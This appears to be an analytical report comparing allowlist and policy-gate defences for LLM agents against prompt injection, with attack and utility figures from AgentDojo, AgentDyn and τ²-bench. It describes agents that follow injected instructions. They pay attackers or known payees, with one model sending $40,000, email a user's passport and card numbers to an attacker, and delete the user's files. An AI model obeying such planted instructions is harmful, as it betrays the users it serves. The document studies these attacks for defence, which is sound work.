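The 16 attacks that still succeeded against Progent were concentrated in a few tasks. Nine occurred during a request to pay a bill "like last month," three during a request to pay the bill in a named file, and four during requests for refunds.

None of these requests contains an account number, so a policy that a model writes from the request alone can't specify the recipient, and it allows payments to the attacker's IBAN. The example of the uploaded bill shows the same weakness of an open-ended first policy. The NOMOS gate takes its rules from a written company policy, which permits payments only to recipients whom the user named or who already appear in the account's transaction history. In the same tasks, it refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker.

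The transaction history also lets the gate allow a legitimate payment when the user says "like last month", because last month's payee is in it. It doesn't help with the bill in the file, because the genuine account number appears only there. The gate blocks that payment along with the attacker's, and it blocked the genuine payment in two of the benign runs.

Progent did better in its own evaluation, which covered more of AgentDojo and used GPT-4o. According to *NOMOS*, automatic policies cut attack success there from 39.9% to 1.0%, while benign utility fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Handwritten policies cut attack success to zero. In the NOMOS comparison, gemma-4-26B also wrote Progent's policies, and a weaker model may write worse ones. *NOMOS* couldn't test the handwritten policies because Progent's public code doesn't include them.

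#### Payments that went to somebody the user knew

The zero-dollar transfer with private data in its subject line was one of the nine attacker goals in the bank. The gate blocked it because of the recipient alone. It also stopped an attack that split its theft into three payments of $10,000, refusing the first for the same reason.

The same rule also let some injected payments through. One injected goal was to pay the attacker and mention in the payment the account number of a friend the user recently had pizza with. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent sent an injected payment to a payee already in the history, nearly always that friend. The gate allowed these payments, which totaled $710, because the recipients were known. AgentDojo didn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

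A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, sent larger sums. It made injected payments to known payees in 11 of 140 runs, totalling $41,250. It sent $40,000 of this in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The official attack success rate was again 0.0%.

These payments would hurt a firm and could benefit a dishonest supplier, though they wouldn't enrich an outside thief. The gate's second rule required the user to have asked for the change, but it counted any payment to a known payee as requested. A rule that ties each payment to a specific request or invoice would close this gap, though the researchers haven't tested one. A spending cap would have limited the loss.

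### When the agent has to find the destination

The researchers wrote a one-page policy for each of AgentDojo's other settings and compiled rules in the same way. The protection carried over, but the cost varied enormously:

| Setting | Attack success, before and after | Benign utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Bank | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
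| Office | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In the travel setting, the user usually names the hotel or the person to email. In Slack, tasks often require the agent to open a link it finds while reading, such as an article a colleague posted, and an attacker's link arrives in the same way. A rule that permits only destinations the user named blocks both links.

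The same limit makes a short domain list useless for a research agent. Most of the benchmark's Slack tasks run into it, but a real firm's may not. An assistant that posts to two fixed channels would lose little if it were restricted to a list of those channels, but the tested rule would refuse even a familiar channel if the user hadn't named it in that request.

#### A rule that never ran

An earlier version of the Slack, travel and office rules protected much less because the rule against unknown recipients looked for an argument called `recipient`. The email tool named its argument `recipients`, and other tools had no such argument. When the rule found nothing to check, it allowed the call.

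In the office setting, five of the six links between a rule and a tool were inactive, and attack success was 7.7%, compared with 7.3% without any rules. In Slack, 14.3% of attacks succeeded. Comparing the argument each rule reads with the arguments each tool accepts revealed the problem without running the agent. Repairing the Slack rules stopped the attacks but cut benign utility from 57.1% to 14.3%, so the broken rules had preserved more utility partly because they weren't working.

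A firm can catch this kind of mistake by sending one forbidden call through every tool after any update.

#### When the user names the attacker

The travel setting also showed that a destination the user names can still be dangerous. In one Llama run, the agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an attacker whose address the user had named in the request. The recipient rule allowed this email as written, and so did the company policy, which prohibited sending such details only to addresses the user hadn't named. No recipient check could have helped, but limiting what the agent could put in the email would have.

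### What the agent learns from a refusal

A firm can make a refusal less disruptive by telling the agent how to continue. *Environment Steering* compares three responses to a blocked call on AgentDyn, a harder extension of AgentDojo that adds shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3 235B, under the same rules each time.

| Response to a blocked call | Change in completed tasks, compared with no defence |
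|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 points |
| Say only that the call broke a security policy | −10.5 points |
| Name the failed rule and the records that may supply the value | +6.5 points |

Attack success fell to about zero in all three cases, so the better explanation did not weaken security. If the office assistant tries to pay an unlisted account on Northgate's invoice, the message should say that payments to Northgate must use the account on file. A refusal without that explanation might lead the assistant to give up or try another unlisted account.

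The agent scores higher with the defence than without it because the benchmark's tasks include planted instructions. An undefended agent often follows those instructions instead of doing the user's task, and blocking a call can return it to that task. The figure is closest to utility under attack, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interfere with normal use.

With these explanations, the agent completed 61% of AgentDyn's tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Nine other defences, including Progent and CaMeL, either stopped most attacks and completed few tasks, or did the reverse. In AgentDojo's office setting, the method raised task completion by 12.7 points and lowered attack success by 23.7 points on average across five models. One of the five, Kimi K2.5, completed fewer tasks because some generated rules were too strict.

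These results depend on more than destination rules. AgentDyn often puts the attacker's text in the same document as information the task needs, so the document's origin can't separate them. In these cases, the system uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent. The hand-corrected example rules came from the same benchmark, so a firm would have to write its own, and they might not work as well.

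Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with several models and report that it consistently reduced successful injections while preserving utility. But its rules draw on known attacks, so the result is evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks only to the extent that the test attacks differed from the known ones.

The drop in completed tasks under CaMeL can vary widely with the underlying model. In its main result, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Singh and Srinivasa. *NOMOS* reports that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list a benign utility of 53.6% for CaMeL with GPT-4o. They took that number from published results because they couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's performance.

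### How much the zeros prove

Several of the systems above reached an attack success rate of zero, but so did a defence with no destination list. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model rewrite every tool result to remove suspicious instructions before the agent saw it. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 57.7% to zero and benign utility from 83.0% to 74.1%. The researchers concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak and called for stronger ones that adapt to the defence.

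A zero on AgentDojo therefore can't show that a list is better than a filter. The reason to prefer a list is that rewording an attack doesn't change the destination. The benchmark's standard attack barely tests this because it uses one fixed style of message. The NOMOS researchers' adapted attack is a better test, but they wrote it themselves, and it worked less often than the standard attack on an undefended agent.

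Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted the standard attack without an allowlist, but other tests by Kodathala suggest that newer models' resistance is uneven. In eight attack scenarios, each run five times, Fable 5 always refused, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the dangerous action at least once in half of the scenarios. In another test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an instruction to leak data when it appeared in a short text but tried to follow it in a longer one. Four of the five models in that test attempted the leak, 12 times in all, and the gateway blocked every attempt, whatever the length of the text.

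In the eight scenarios, the gateway also reduced successful attacks to zero for all 15 models. This is weak evidence of its quality, because the result follows from a policy that denied those tools to the person making the request. The same is true of the allowlist that Rahman and Kim tested.

#### Who ran the tests

Each system's developers ran its main tests. Kodathala wrote aiAuthZ alone but published the code, so others can check it. The NOMOS team works at a company that keeps its software private, though it has released the rules, the policies and some logs. The team wrote the policies for all four AgentDojo settings and revised the banking policy after seeing runs without attacks. It acknowledges that the 70.8% benign utility was therefore not measured on tasks that were new to the system.

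AgentDojo's attackers are also more limited than real ones, because they can change the text in a record but can't create a new record. Nobody in the simulated bank can send the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history, as address poisoners do on blockchains, so NOMOS's result of zero doesn't cover this attack.

#### Errors in the scoring

AgentDojo can count an attack as successful even when the gate stopped it. One Slack attack goal is to invite the attacker's user, add that user to a channel and then remove them. The benchmark's checker for this goal looks at the calls the agent issued, not at what happened in Slack. Llama issued all three calls despite being refused each time, and *NOMOS* reports that the checker scored 11 such runs as successful attacks. This produced an official attack success rate of 10.5%, although the attacker's user never got into Slack.

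The checker also scored two office runs as successful attacks because the conversation had grown too long for the model. In total, it flagged 21 of Llama's gated runs, but a harmful call went through in only two.

The checker also wrongly ignored the diverted payments and nine office runs in which the agent deleted the user's own emails or files on the attacker's orders. Those office attacks failed overall because the gate blocked every attempt to send private data to the attacker, but the deletions would still matter to the user. A better test would list every change to the simulated accounts and check which ones the user wanted.

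Custom checkers can also miss leaks. Singh and Srinivasa finalized their detector for leaked secrets before one set of 72 runs, and it missed three leaks that they later found by decoding the delivered data. Decoding doesn't catch every disguised leak either, so their count is a minimum.

The NOMOS team found a similar problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. In its simulated shop, a refund may go only to the original payment method or a gift card. The team's handwritten checker let through a refund to a different card, and the compiled gate had no rule against it. The checker also missed exchanges of an item for itself. Once the team added both rules to the checker, the share of gate-approved changes that it flagged as breaking a rule rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The original figure was low partly because the gate and the checker had the same gaps.

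### Channels with little or no data

The evidence is best for bank transfers, and there is some for email and chat. None of these tests covers virtual cards limited to one merchant, stablecoin wallets, link previews or redirects from approved sites. The closest large count for shared domains is still the 2016 study of websites' content security policies.

The tests of network access covered here were all small and run in a laboratory. Singh and Srinivasa used real requests, but sent them to servers on their own machine and tested only one model.

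To stop secrets from leaking through the approved upload service, they also tried a fixed format for the status report. Requiring an exact match blocked both attacks but also rejected both harmless reports, which differed only in formatting. When the software put the report into a standard form before comparing it, both harmless reports went through and both attacks still failed. That version was tested in only four runs, but the results suggest that reports, like addresses, need a standard form before an exact comparison.

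Laboratory tasks can't show how often a list would interrupt a particular firm, because that depends on how often the firm deals with new destinations. If the office assistant pays the same twelve suppliers every month, a payee list might refuse one genuine bill a quarter. In a firm that hires new contractors every week, such a list would need constant attention. Useful field data would include the number of blocked requests, how many were legitimate, and how long people took to approve them. Products that log refusals already record the first figure, but someone has to review the entries to get the second.

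A firm can estimate what an allowlist would block before switching it on. *NOMOS* describes replaying recorded tool calls through the rules to see which ones they would have refused. In a simulated telecoms company, the policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler, which turns the policy into rules, instead banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests from runs in which the agent had completed its task.

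The firm could replay three months of the office assistant's emails, payments and web look-ups against the allowlist, and have somebody sort the refusals into missing entries and genuine mistakes. This would estimate how much legitimate work the list would block. It wouldn't show what the assistant would have done after a refusal, and the three months may contain no attacks. The forbidden test calls show whether each rule is running.
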